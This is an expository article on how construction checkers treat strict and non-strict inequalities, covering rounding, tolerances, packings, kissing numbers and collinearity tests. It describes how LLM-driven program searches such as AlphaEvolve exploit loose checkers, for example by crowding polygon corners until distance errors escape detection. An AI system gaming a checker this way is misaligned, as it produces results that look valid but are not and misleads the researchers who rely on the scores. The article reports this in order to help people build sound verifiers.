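# Strict and non-strict constraints in programs that check mathematical constructions

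## What a construction checker decides

Many mathematical problems are about how large or how small a quantity can be. One example is to find the largest possible sum of the radii of 26 circles that fit into a unit square without overlapping. If someone lists 26 centres and 26 radii and the circles fit, the largest possible sum is at least the sum of the listed radii. An explicit object offered as proof of a bound is called a construction. A construction bounds the best possible value from one side only. In this example, no list of circles can prove that a better list does not exist.

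A construction checker is a program that decides whether a construction meets the conditions of the problem and then computes its score, which for the circles is the sum of the radii. The literature also calls it a verifier, an evaluator or a harness. A construction that meets every condition is feasible. Checkers can be very short. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried to maximize the total side length of squares with disjoint interiors placed inside a unit square. Their checker returned minus infinity if two squares intersected or one extended outside the unit square, and otherwise returned that total.

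The first difficulty is the word "intersected". Two squares that share an edge have a line segment in common, but the problem permits them because their interiors are disjoint. Good packings tend to meet limits like this one exactly, since a packing with slack can usually be improved.

### The loop around the checker

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name, in which large language models rewrite programs that produce constructions. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which does the checker's job. In each round, the system draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt. A language model responds with an edit. The system applies it, runs the new program through the evaluation function, and stores the program with its score. Programs that score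 well are used as starting points for later ones. For a problem about graphs (networks of points and links), the evaluation function runs the evolved program to obtain a graph, tests whether the graph has the required property, and returns the graph's size.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a variant in which the evolved program itself searches for constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search that uses little compute to go through millions of candidates. A search that large is fairly likely to find a gap in the checker that nobody would find by hand.

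*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) separates the code that evolves from the harness, which stays fixed during a run. Changes to the evolving code affect the search strategy, but a change to the harness alters the meaning of the experiment, even if it only replaces "less than" with "at most" in a checker.

### The vocabulary of the boundary

A strict constraint might require a number x to be less than 1, while the corresponding non-strict constraint would also allow x to equal 1.

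A strict constraint uses "less than" or "greater than" and excludes equality, so 1 does not satisfy x < 1. A non-strict constraint uses "at most" or "at least" and allows equality, so 1 satisfies x ≤ 1. A boundary case is a construction for which at least one constraint is at equality, here x = 1. Slack is the amount by which a construction satisfies a constraint beyond equality, so 0.97 has a slack of 0.03 and 1 has none. A strict constraint requires some slack but sets no minimum amount.

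The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on lies in the set of numbers less than 1, but it converges to 1, which is outside the set. This set is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary points. Including 1 in the set makes it closed, meaning that it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences.

The supremum is the least upper bound of the achievable values, and it is a maximum only if some construction attains it. The numbers up to and including 1 and the numbers below 1 both have supremum 1. In the first set, 1 is also the maximum, but the second set has no maximum, because for any number below 1 there is a larger one that is still below 1. If a theorem only concerns the size of the supremum, the choice between the two conditions often makes no difference, and mathematicians can be casual about it. A program has to use one condition or the other, because it receives a particular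 x, perhaps x = 1, and must return yes or no.

Careful authors state in the problem whether each constraint is strict. In *Packings in containers*, Pchelina requires n points to lie within distance R of a centre and at least d from one another, both non-strict conditions, and defines the largest possible d in a circle of radius 1 as a maximum. This maximum exists because the smallest distance between two points varies continuously as the points move, and a continuous quantity on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum. If the points had to be more than d apart, the possible values of d would have a supremum but no maximum.

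People can choose how much slack they have by choosing what to claim. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) studies how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A formula turns each certificate into a fraction, and a larger fraction means a stronger bound. One certificate gives about 4.334 divided by 285.676, or 0.01517. Claiming that whole fraction would leave no slack. Claiming only 0.015 leaves the numerator about 0.049 larger than the inequality requires, which is far more than ordinary rounding error. The paper still recommends using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true value, before publishing the bound.

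### Rounding, and two opposite uses of a tolerance

Floating-point arithmetic, the standard arithmetic of computers, rounds most results to about 16 significant digits. It works in binary, where 0.1 and 0.2 have no finite expansion, so the computer stores both with a small error. Their computed sum is 0.30000000000000004, which exceeds the stored value of 0.3 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the test 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 returns false. Exact arithmetic, which uses integers, fractions or algebraic numbers and never rounds, adds 1/10 and 2/10 to get 3/10, and the test returns true. Exact arithmetic is slower, and searches usually run in floating point.

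Programmers tend to deal with this by adding a tolerance. The word covers two things that pull in opposite directions.

Adding a tolerance to a constraint lets small violations pass. For example, the code may test x ≤ 1 + 10⁻⁹ instead of x ≤ 1. Every feasible number then passes, provided the rounding error is smaller than the tolerance, but so do some infeasible ones. A program that maximises x will therefore reach 1.000000001, the largest number that passes. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives an example from causal statistics, in which a program tests a proposed formula by comparing numbers and treats any difference below 10⁻⁶ as zero. In one family of examples, a wrong formula is off by (1/2)^(r+1), where r is a parameter of the family. When r is 19 or more, this error is below 10⁻⁶, so the program can accept the wrong formula.

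A demanding tolerance adds a safety margin. To enforce x ≤ 1, the code tests x ≤ 1 − 10⁻⁹, so everything that passes is feasible as long as the rounding error stays below the margin, but x = 1 now fails. Georgiev and colleagues used a margin when they searched for sets of points, no three of them on a line, that contain no convex polygon with a given number of corners. Their checker returned minus infinity whenever two points were too close together or three points formed a triangle of very small area. A rule like that rejects some valid configurations along with those whose validity would depend on a rounding error.

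With either kind of tolerance, it hardly matters whether the operator is "less than" or "at most", because the threshold is now 1.000000001 or 0.999999999, and most problems have nothing of mathematical interest at exactly those values.

Programmers also need a reason for the size of a tolerance. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) studies the simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimising under linear constraints. The method repeatedly compares computed numbers with thresholds. Its floating-point version requires a tolerance larger than the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of a single rounding. Its guarantee of correct decisions depends on choosing the two consistently, so the guarantee doesn't cover a tolerance that a programmer copies from an earlier project.

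### Three places where the boundary is decided

A checker might test whether two circles with radii r₁ and r₂, whose centres lie a distance d apart, satisfy r₁ + r₂ ≤ d. When the circles touch externally, the two sides are equal, and whether the pair passes depends on the mathematical statement, the comparison operator in the code and the arithmetic used to evaluate the two sides.

A single word in the problem statement can determine whether a constraint is strict. Georgiev and colleagues ask for "disjoint open disks". An open disc excludes its boundary, so two open discs that touch have no point in common, and the condition is r₁ + r₂ ≤ d, where r₁ and r₂ are the radii and d is the distance between the centres. Closed discs that touch share a point, so their condition is r₁ + r₂ < d. With a phrase such as "the circles must not overlap", a programmer has to guess whether touching is allowed.

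Because checkers often test for failure, it is easy to write an operator that doesn't match the statement. To allow touching circles, the code must reject only when r₁ + r₂ > d. A programmer who writes ≥ instead, perhaps thinking of the "or equal" in the original condition, makes the constraint strict.

Arithmetic adds errors of its own, even when statement and operator agree. The table gives three touching pairs in standard double precision.

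| Radii | Distance d | Computed r₁ + r₂ | Test "at most d" | Test "less than d" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | passes | fails |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 | fails | fails |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7999999999999999 | passes | passes |

In exact arithmetic, all of these pairs pass "at most" and fail "less than". In binary, only 0.25 and 0.5 do, because they are stored without error. Rounding makes the program reject radii 0.1 and 0.2 even when the statement and the operator are both non-strict, and accept 0.1 and 0.7 even when both are strict. Errors can also cancel. If the statement permits touching but the code wrongly tests "less than", the pair 0.1 and 0.7 still correctly passes. A few test cases may therefore not show which operator the code contains.

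Some designs avoid the comparison altogether. Bérczi describes a toy checker for packing equal circles in the unit square, in which a construction consists of the centres only and the checker computes the radius. With centres cᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), that radius is

r = min( minᵢ {xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, yᵢ, 1 − yᵢ}, ½ minᵢ<ⱼ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ ),

that is, the smallest distance from any centre to a wall or half the smallest distance between two centres, whichever is less. For centres at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) the walls give 0.25, half the distance between the centres is about 0.354, and the score is 0.25. The search never proposes a radius, so it cannot propose one that is too large. The formula still settles the mathematical question, in favour of touching, and rounding can still make r come out a hair too big. Bérczi mentions subtracting a small penalty for numerical instability.

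Disagreements between arithmetics are hard to notice. *NeuralCert* (2026) combines a floating-point stage that proposes results with an exact stage that certifies them, and it documents the defects that led to each new version of the certifier. All but one of these defects were silent disagreements between the two stages, and none of those disagreements showed up in small cases.

### What the search rewards

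A mathematician who submits two circles that overlap by a billionth has made a mistake. A search that maximises the sum of the radii will produce the same overlap because it raises the score. The search keeps whatever the checker accepts, and only the checker represents the problem the user had in mind.

Tao, one of the mathematicians who ran the AlphaEvolve experiments, gives an example in *math discovery at scale* (2025). The team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distance from it, and the first checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points so close together that the differences between distances were too small for the checker to detect. The result was close to a degenerate case, in which corners merge and the polygon collapses to a simpler one. For the published experiments, Georgiev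 and colleagues divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding the corners no longer helped. Tao's general advice is to use exact or interval arithmetic and to score by the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain.

An impossible score sometimes reveals that a checker is faulty. In an experiment on triangles in graphs, Georgiev and colleagues noticed that AlphaEvolve's score was better than a value already proved to be the best possible, so they repaired the scoring. On an open problem, a score better than any known result doesn't reveal an error, because it could also be the improvement researchers are hoping for.

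Writing a sound checker is therefore a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered the system towards valid solutions. The checker used during a search can also differ from the one that verifies the final result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) found a new bound on the exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. It ran the search in floating point and then recomputed every quantity in exact fractions.

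A loose boundary matters more when the claimed gain is small, and the gains are often small. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems, each time "in a small way", and matched it for 36. A tolerance of a billionth could easily explain a gain in the ninth decimal place of a sum of 26 radii, but not one in the third.

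## Why the best packings touch, and when strictness changes the answer

The effect of replacing "at most" with "less than" in a packing problem depends on the kind of score. When the score can take any value in a range, as a sum of radii can, packings that satisfy the strict version can usually get arbitrarily close to the best non-strict score but can't reach it. A count of spheres is a whole number, so some packing always achieves the largest count, but that count may be smaller under the strict version.

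### Why a best packing exists

The extreme value theorem, which guaranteed a maximum for Pchelina's spread-out points, holds for any continuous function on a nonempty, closed and bounded set. To apply it to circles, we treat a whole packing as a single point. Each circle has two coordinates and a radius, so a packing of 26 circles is a point in 78-dimensional space. The sum of the radii is a continuous function on that space.

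Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used a language model to improve ten records for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, and wrote out the conditions in full. A circle with centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ must satisfy

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ,

every pair of circles must satisfy

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²,

and every radius must satisfy rᵢ > 0.

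These conditions describe a bounded set, because the coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and no radius exceeds ½. Without the condition that radii are positive, the set is also closed, because the remaining conditions are non-strict. Suppose a sequence of packings that meet these conditions converged to an arrangement in which two circles overlapped by 0.01. Overlap depends continuously on positions and radii, so the same two circles would overlap by nearly 0.01 in packings late in the sequence, which the conditions forbid. If the pair condition had ">" instead of "≥", the set would not be closed, because pairs of circles with gaps of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on can converge to a pair that touches.

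That leaves the strict constraint rᵢ > 0. A circle can shrink towards a point, and the limit then falls outside the set. We can fix this by allowing radius zero, applying the theorem, and checking that the best packing contains no circle of radius zero. A circle of positive radius inside the square never reaches a corner, so there is room for another small circle near a corner. If a packing contained a circle of radius zero, moving it there and letting it grow would increase the sum of the radii. The best packing therefore has only positive radii, so it is also the best under Sander's conditions.

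*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) defines the best sum for 26 circles as a supremum, so it does not have to show that a best packing exists. Agarwal proves that every packing has a sum strictly below about 2.71692, but claims only that the supremum is at most that number. This caution is reasonable because numbers that are all below a bound can still have that bound as their supremum. In this case, however, the extreme value theorem shows that some packing attains the supremum, so the supremum is also strictly below the bound.

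The theorem does not help find that packing. Agarwal's lower bound, from the best packing known, is about 2.63598, and the true value could be up to 0.081 higher. Even for equal circles in a square, Pchelina lists proved optima only for 1 to 33 circles and for 36.

### Why the best packing has contacts

Suppose one circle in a packing touches neither a wall nor another circle, and let δ be the smallest gap around it. The circle's radius can grow by δ without breaking any condition, which increases the sum of the radii by δ. In a packing with the largest possible sum, every circle must therefore touch a wall or another circle.

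Under strict constraints, the same argument shows that no best packing exists. Every circle in a strictly feasible packing has some slack δ > 0 on all sides, so any one circle can grow by δ/2. The resulting packing is still strictly feasible and has a larger sum of radii.

Good packings have far more contacts than this argument requires. A packing of 26 circles must satisfy 429 conditions, 104 on walls and 325 on pairs, and Agarwal reports 78 contacts in the best-known packing. There are also 78 coordinates and radii, which is probably not a coincidence, because 78 unknowns generally need 78 equations to fix them. A checker that wrongly used strict comparisons in exact arithmetic would find a violation at each of the 78 contacts in the ideal packing.

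Contacts are less widespread when all circles must have the same radius. One loose circle cannot grow alone, so the argument shows only that there is a contact somewhere. *Rigidity of spherical codes* (Cohn, Jiao and colleagues, 2011) mentions computer experiments in which the best arrangements of points spread out on a sphere seem to contain "rattlers", points that touch no others. Nobody had analysed such a case rigorously at the time.

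### Open discs and closed discs

The "disjoint open disks" in the AlphaEvolve problem paper can touch, because open disks do not include the point of contact, but disjoint closed disks cannot. The table compares these two wordings with two others in use.

| Wording | Condition on a pair | Touching |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint open discs | r₁ + r₂ ≤ d | allowed |
| Closed discs with disjoint interiors | r₁ + r₂ ≤ d | allowed |
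| Disjoint closed discs | r₁ + r₂ < d | forbidden |
| Non-overlapping circles | not stated | needs a definition |

Agarwal uses closed discs with disjoint interiors. *Configuration Spaces of Equal Spheres Touching a Given Sphere* (Kusner, Kusner and colleagues, 2016) defines "non-overlapping" as having disjoint interiors. The prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026), another system in which language models evolve programs, requires "non-overlapping circles" but does not define the term.

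The same question arises at the edges of the square. An open disc that touches an edge lies inside the square whether or not the square includes its edges. A closed disc that touches an edge lies inside only if the square includes that edge, and Agarwal specifies a square that includes all its edges.

A checker can also measure overlap instead of comparing distances. For packing copies of a shape into a larger copy, Georgiev and colleagues added the area of every pairwise intersection to a score they wanted to minimise. Shapes that share only an edge or a corner have an intersection of area zero, so touching adds nothing to the score.

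### Two circles in a unit square

With two circles the whole problem can be solved by hand. Let s be the sum of the radii, r₁ + r₂. Each centre is at least its own radius away from the left and right walls, so the horizontal distance between the centres is at most 1 − s. The vertical distance is at most 1 − s for the same reason. By Pythagoras, the distance d between the centres satisfies

d ≤ √2 (1 − s).

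The circles may touch but not overlap, so s ≤ d. Combining the two inequalities gives s ≤ √2 (1 − s), and solving for s gives

s ≤ √2 / (1 + √2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.5858.

Two equal circles in opposite corners, each with radius 1 − √2/2 ≈ 0.2929, reach this value exactly. The circles touch each other, and each touches two walls. Another solution, with the same sum of radii, has a circle of radius 0.5 in the middle of the square and one of radius about 0.0858 in a corner.

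If touching is not allowed, the condition s ≤ d becomes s < d, and the same algebra gives s < 2 − √2, or about 0.5858. Packings can still come arbitrarily close to this bound. For example, if the two equal circles keep their centres and have radii of 0.29, 0.2928 or 0.29289, the sums are 0.58, 0.5856 and 0.58578, and each packing has slack everywhere. So 2 − √2 is the maximum under the non-strict constraints, but under the strict ones it is a supremum that no packing attains.

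A program that stores the radii in floating point cannot attain a sum of exactly 2 − √2, whether the constraints are strict or non-strict. Every floating-point number is rational, and so is the sum of any two, but 2 − √2 is irrational. If a checker reports a sum equal to 2 − √2 to 16 digits, the agreement is due to rounding.

### When both versions share one value

The two-circle example follows a general rule. If every touching arrangement is a limit of strictly feasible ones, the strict and non-strict versions have the same best value. This is because some sequence of strictly feasible packings converges to a best packing under the non-strict constraints. The score is continuous, so their scores converge to the best score. The rule holds even if only one of the best packings is such a limit.

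For circles with free radii, the sequence is easy to build by keeping all centres in place and multiplying every radius by 1 − ε, for a small positive ε. Two circles that touched now have a gap of ε(rᵢ + rⱼ), a circle that touched a wall has a gap of εrᵢ, and the total score is multiplied by 1 − ε. For 26 circles with a sum of about 2.636, an ε of 10⁻¹² lowers the score by less than 3 × 10⁻¹². Sander's checker, which has zero tolerance for violations, includes a similar step, a "strict feasibility shrink" meant to remove artefacts of numerical precision. The missing definition in the *SeaEvo* prompt therefore does not change the target value of the search.

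The rule fails when the objects have a fixed size and can't shrink. For example, two circles of radius exactly 1 − √2/2 fit into the unit square, in opposite corners, only if they may touch. If touching is forbidden, there are no feasible packings, and so no sequence of them that leads to the touching one. All questions about how many objects of a fixed size fit somewhere are of this type.

### Counting spheres around a sphere

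A kissing configuration is a set of equal, non-overlapping spheres that all touch one central sphere of the same size. The kissing number of a dimension is the largest possible number of outer spheres. Contact with the central sphere is part of the definition, so the choice between a strict and a non-strict constraint determines only whether the outer spheres may touch each other.

When two outer spheres touch, their centres and the centre of the central sphere form an equilateral triangle, so the two spheres are 60° apart as seen from the middle. The problem is to find as many directions as possible that are pairwise at least 60° apart, or more than 60° apart if neighbours may not touch. Kusner and colleagues treat both sets of arrangements for a general angle θ. The set with angles of at least θ is closed and bounded, and its interior, the set with angles greater than θ, is open.

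Let θ(N) be the largest angle by which N directions can all be separated from one another. By the extreme value theorem, some arrangement attains this angle. N spheres fit under the non-strict rule if θ(N) is at least 60°, and under the strict rule if θ(N) is greater than 60°, so the two rules give different answers for N only when θ(N) is exactly 60°.

| Dimension | N | θ(N) | Fit if neighbours may touch | Fit if they may not |
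|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 72° | yes | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 60° | yes | no |
| 2 | 7 | 51.4° | no | no |
| 3 | 12 | 63.43° | yes | yes |
| 3 | 13 | 57.14° | no | no |
| 8 | 240 | 60° | yes | no |
| 8 | 241 | below 60° | no | no |

In the plane the spheres are circles, and the angles between neighbours, measured from the centre of the middle circle, add up to 360°. Each angle must be at least 60° to avoid overlap, so six equal circles fit around a central one only if every angle is exactly 60° and each circle touches its neighbours. If touching is forbidden, only five fit, and they can be 72° apart, well above the 60° minimum.

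In three dimensions the kissing number is 12 under both rules, because 60° lies between θ(13) and θ(12). Kusner and colleagues tabulate both values. Twelve spheres leave so much room that David Gregory, who discussed the problem with Newton in 1694, believed 13 would fit. Schütte and van der Waerden proved rigorously in 1953 that they do not.

The best arrangement puts the twelve spheres at the corners of a regular icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. None of the twelve touches another, and they could all grow to about 1.1085 times the central sphere's radius before touching. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to spread 12 points on a sphere of radius 1, it found this arrangement, with a smallest distance between points of 1.05146222. Equal spheres touch when their points are 60° apart, which is a distance of 1. The distance found is about 0.05 larger, too much to be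 a rounding error.

In the familiar arrangement of twelve spheres around a central one, as in a pile of cannonballs, each of the twelve touches four of the others. A strict checker would correctly reject this arrangement but accept the icosahedral one, so a programmer who tested only the cannonball arrangement might wrongly conclude that the strict kissing number is below 12.

Integer coordinates are enough to show the difference. The twelve vectors (0, ±1, ±1), (±1, 0, ±1) and (±1, ±1, 0) point to the cannonball positions. Vectors of equal length are more than 60° apart exactly when their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is less than half their squared length. Here the squared length is 2 and the largest dot product between different vectors is 1, exactly half. For the twelve vectors (0, ±2, ±3), (±3, 0, ±2) and (±2, ±3, 0), the squared length is 13 and the largest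 dot product is 6, which is less than 6.5. This proves, without any rounding, that twelve spheres fit without touching one another.

Both sets belong to a family, (0, ±1, ±t) and its cyclic rearrangements. As t rises from 1 to the golden ratio, about 1.618, the arrangement moves continuously from the cannonball pattern to the icosahedron, and the smallest angle rises from 60° to 63.43°. The cannonball arrangement is therefore a limit of strictly feasible arrangements with spheres of the same size. The slack is easy to miss because the spheres have to move together. As Cohn and colleagues point out, no single sphere in the cannonball arrangement can move while the other eleven stay in place.

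### Eight dimensions

The 240 spheres in eight dimensions come from the E8 lattice, a highly symmetric grid of points. Their directions are the 112 vectors with two coordinates equal to ±1 and six equal to 0, together with the 128 vectors whose coordinates are all ±½, with an even number of minus signs. Every vector has squared length 2, and the largest dot product between two different vectors is 1, so the closest pairs are exactly 60° apart, as with the cannonballs. Each sphere touches 56 of the others, for a total of 6,720 contacts.

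These contacts alone don't show that strictness lowers the count, because in three dimensions a different arrangement of twelve spheres had no contacts. Bannai and Sloane (1981), in *Uniqueness of Certain Spherical Codes*, rule out such an alternative in eight dimensions. They prove that, apart from rotations and reflections, there is only one way to arrange 240 non-overlapping unit spheres around another. Any 240 spheres that satisfied the strict rule would also satisfy the non-strict one, so they would have to form this arrangement, known as E8. But the spheres in E8 touch one another, so at most 239 can fit under the strict rule. Bannai and Sloane prove the same uniqueness for the 196,560 spheres of the best arrangement in 24 dimensions, which also has contacts, so strictness lowers that count too.

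The argument does not show that 239 spheres fit under the strict rule. Removing one sphere from the E8 arrangement leaves thousands of contacts among the others, and strictness can lower the maximum by more than one. In three dimensions, six directions can be pairwise at least 90° apart, for example up, down, left, right, forward and back. According to the table by Kusner and colleagues, if five directions are spread as far apart as possible, the smallest angle between any two is also exactly 90°. Requiring more than 90° therefore reduces the maximum from six directions to four.

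Rigidity is a weaker substitute for uniqueness. Cohn and colleagues call an arrangement jammed if the only motions that keep the points at least as far apart as before are rotations of the whole. They prove that the E8 arrangement is jammed, so nudging its spheres can't open the contacts between them, as it can in the cannonball pattern. Apart from that pattern, all the best kissing configurations known in up to twelve dimensions in 2011 were jammed, including the 582 spheres in eleven dimensions, a record that later searches have broken. Where nobody has proved uniqueness, jamming alone doesn't settle whether the strict count is lower, because an entirely different arrangement of the same size could have slack.

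## Points on a line, flat triangles and ties

Some problems depend only on whether an equality holds exactly, unlike packing problems, where equality is the edge of a range of allowed distances. For example, a set with no three points on a line becomes invalid only when some triple lines up exactly, and a triple that bends by a billionth of a degree is still valid. A checker for such a problem must distinguish zero from very small numbers, which floating-point arithmetic does badly. The problem statement must also specify how to treat flat triangles and ties.

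### The determinant test

Three points p = (p₁, p₂), q = (q₁, q₂) and r = (r₁, r₂) lie on a line if the slope from p to q equals the slope from p to r:

(q₂ − p₂) / (q₁ − p₁) = (r₂ − p₂) / (r₁ − p₁).

A vertical line would make this divide by zero. Multiplying out avoids that and leaves one number to compare with zero:

D = (q₁ − p₁)(r₂ − p₂) − (q₂ − p₂)(r₁ − p₁).

This number is the determinant of the 2-by-2 matrix whose rows are the vectors from p to q and from p to r. Its absolute value is twice the area of the triangle pqr. It is positive if r lies to the left of the line going from p to q, negative if r lies to the right, and zero if r is on the line. CGAL, a software library for geometric computation, has a function that distinguishes these three cases, which CGAL's *2D Geometric Predicates* lists as left turn, right turn and collinear.

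For the points (0, 3), (1, 6) and (2, 9), D = 1 × 6 − 3 × 2 = 0, so they are collinear. Double-precision arithmetic computes this D exactly because it represents every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) without error.

Dividing the heights by ten gives (0, 0.3), (1, 0.6) and (2, 0.9), one of three triples in CGAL's test program *Kernel_23/surprising.cpp*. D is still zero in exact arithmetic. In double precision, 0.9 − 0.3 evaluates to 0.6000000000000001 and D to 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the test reports a left turn.

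The computer cannot store 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 exactly, and the three points it stores bend to the left, with an exact D of 2⁻⁵⁴. The arithmetic then adds a second error by doubling this value, but it keeps the sign. The sign is therefore correct for the stored points but wrong for the points the user meant.

The arithmetic can also get the sign of D wrong even when the coordinates are stored exactly. Let u = 2⁻⁵³, the gap between neighbouring double-precision numbers from 0.5 to 1, and take p = (0.5 + 47u, 0.5 + 49u), q = (12, 12) and r = (24, 24). The computer stores all six coordinates exactly. Point p lies slightly above the diagonal through q and r, and the exact D is 12 × (49u − 47u) = 24u, a left turn. But numbers near 11.5 are 16u apart and numbers near 23.5 are 32u apart, so the four subtractions lose most of the difference between 47u and 49u. The multiplications then round to multiples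 of 512u, and the computed D is −512u. The table gives this case and three others.

| Points | Exact D for the stored points | Computed D | Computed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), (1, 6), (2, 9) | 0 | 0 | collinear, correct |
| (0, 0.3), (1, 0.6), (2, 0.9) | 0.5u | u | left turn, correct only for the stored points |
| (0.5, 0.5 + u), (12, 12), (24, 24) | 12u | 0 | collinear, wrong |
| (0.5 + 47u, 0.5 + 49u), (12, 12), (24, 24) | 24u | −512u | right turn, wrong |

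Programs that combine many such tests can fail badly, because the results may contradict one another. In *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations* (2006), Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues constructed inputs that make simple programs for the convex hull (the smallest convex polygon around a set of points) fail in many different ways.

### Why a tolerance doesn't repair it

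A checker with a small tolerance τ treats three points as collinear whenever D is between −τ and τ. It therefore rejects valid triples that are nearly collinear if the problem forbids collinear ones, and wrongly counts them as collinear if collinear triples improve the score.

The size of τ is also hard to choose. Shrinking a figure by a factor of 1,000 does not change which points are collinear, but it divides every D by a million. Fixing the scale removes this problem, but a suitable τ still depends on the number of points. Suppose 1,001 points lie in a unit square divided into 500 vertical strips of width 0.002. Some strip contains at least three of the points, and a triangle inside a strip has at most half the strip's area, which is 0.001. A checker that rejects triangles of area 0.001 or less will therefore reject every set of 1,001 points in the square. The same argument works for any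 fixed positive threshold, given enough points. Georgiev and colleagues cite a stronger bound for the Heilbronn problem, which asks how large the smallest triangle can be. For n points, its area is at most a constant times n^(−7/6).

In any finite set with no collinear triple, the smallest triangle has positive area, so the set passes the check if τ is small enough for that set. A small enough shift of every point also leaves the sign of every D unchanged, so we can move the points to rational coordinates and then scale them up to integers. A problem that only forbids collinear triples therefore has a solution with integer coordinates whenever it has any solution.

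Georgiev and colleagues searched for sets of points that contain no convex polygon with k corners, using a margin that excluded triangles that were too small. For every k up to 8, they found such a set with 2^(k−2) points, which matches the largest known. When they added one more point, one convex k-gon always remained. Other mathematicians had already proved for k up to 6 that a set of that size must contain one. For k = 7 and 8 the question is open, and a search with a margin could miss an example whose triangles are too thin.

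Small errors matter more in problems that require points to lie on lines. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for arrangements of n points and m lines with as many incidences as possible, where an incidence is a point that lies on a line. They judged floating point unusable for this, so they restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid with lines chosen to pass through as many grid points as possible. The restriction excludes some arrangements, because they cannot be drawn on an integer grid and moving their points to nearby fractions would destroy the incidences.

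### Adaptive predicates

The standard remedy is to calculate D only as precisely as needed to determine its sign. Shewchuk's *Adaptive Precision Floating-Point Arithmetic and Fast Robust Geometric Predicates* (1997) provides public C code that does this for ordinary floating-point inputs.

The program starts with the usual calculation and bounds its error. Each of the two products in D involves three roundings, two in the subtractions and one in the multiplication. Each rounding has a relative error of at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the two products together are off by at most about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of their sizes. The last subtraction rounds too, but that can't change the sign. If the computed D is larger in absolute value than the bound, its sign is certain and the program stops. For the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), D is 1 and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the first calculation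 is enough.

For the triple with the wrong sign, both products are about 270 and the error bound is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³. The computed D of −512u, about −5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, is smaller in magnitude than the bound, so its sign is uncertain and the program continues with more digits, if necessary until the result is exact. *Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates* states that the running time depends on how uncertain the result is and is usually small. Near-collinear triples take extra time, and the rest take little longer than before.

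The method still can't recover a decimal that the computer rounded when storing it. For the heights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 it will report a left turn, which is correct for the stored points. This is harmless in a problem that forbids collinear triples, because the checker can treat the stored numbers as the construction. Someone who wants credit for a collinear triple has to submit fractions or whole numbers.

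### Does a flat triangle count?

Exact arithmetic can prove that D is zero, but it can't determine whether the problem allows that. For example, a problem might require a set of grid points with no isosceles triangle, that is, no triangle with two equal sides. The points 1, 2 and 3 on a number line form a flat triangle with two equal sides, so whether the set can contain three such points depends on whether the problem counts flat triangles.

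When nine points lie in a row, every triangle they form is flat. All nine pass if flat triangles don't count. If they do, no three of the chosen points may be equally spaced, so at most five can be kept, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9.

Six points are impossible. Three consecutive points are equally spaced, so each of the blocks 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 can contain at most two chosen points, and six points would require exactly two in each. If the middle block contains 4 and 5, then 3 is ruled out by 3, 4, 5, so the first block contains 1 and 2. Then 7 is ruled out by 1, 4, 7, which leaves 8 and 9, but 2, 5 and 8 are equally spaced. By symmetry, choosing 5 and 6 also fails. If the middle block contains 4 and 6, then 2 and 8 are ruled out, which leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9, but 1, 4 and 7 are equally spaced.

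Both conventions are in use. Georgiev and colleagues forbid a "(possibly flat) isosceles triangle" and add a formula requiring that, for distinct points a, b and c in the set, the distance from a to b is different from the distance from b to c. The word "distinct" is necessary because if a, b and c could all be the same point, both distances would be zero, and only the empty set would pass.

In the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *A271914* covers rectangular grids and doesn't count three collinear points as a triangle. *A271907* covers square grids and rules out any three points A, B and C with |AB| = |BC|. It doesn't mention flat triangles, but read literally, its formula forbids three equally spaced points on a line. Yet *A271914* identifies *A271907* with its own values for square grids, where such points are allowed. A programmer who codes the formula may therefore write a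 stricter checker than the one behind the published numbers.

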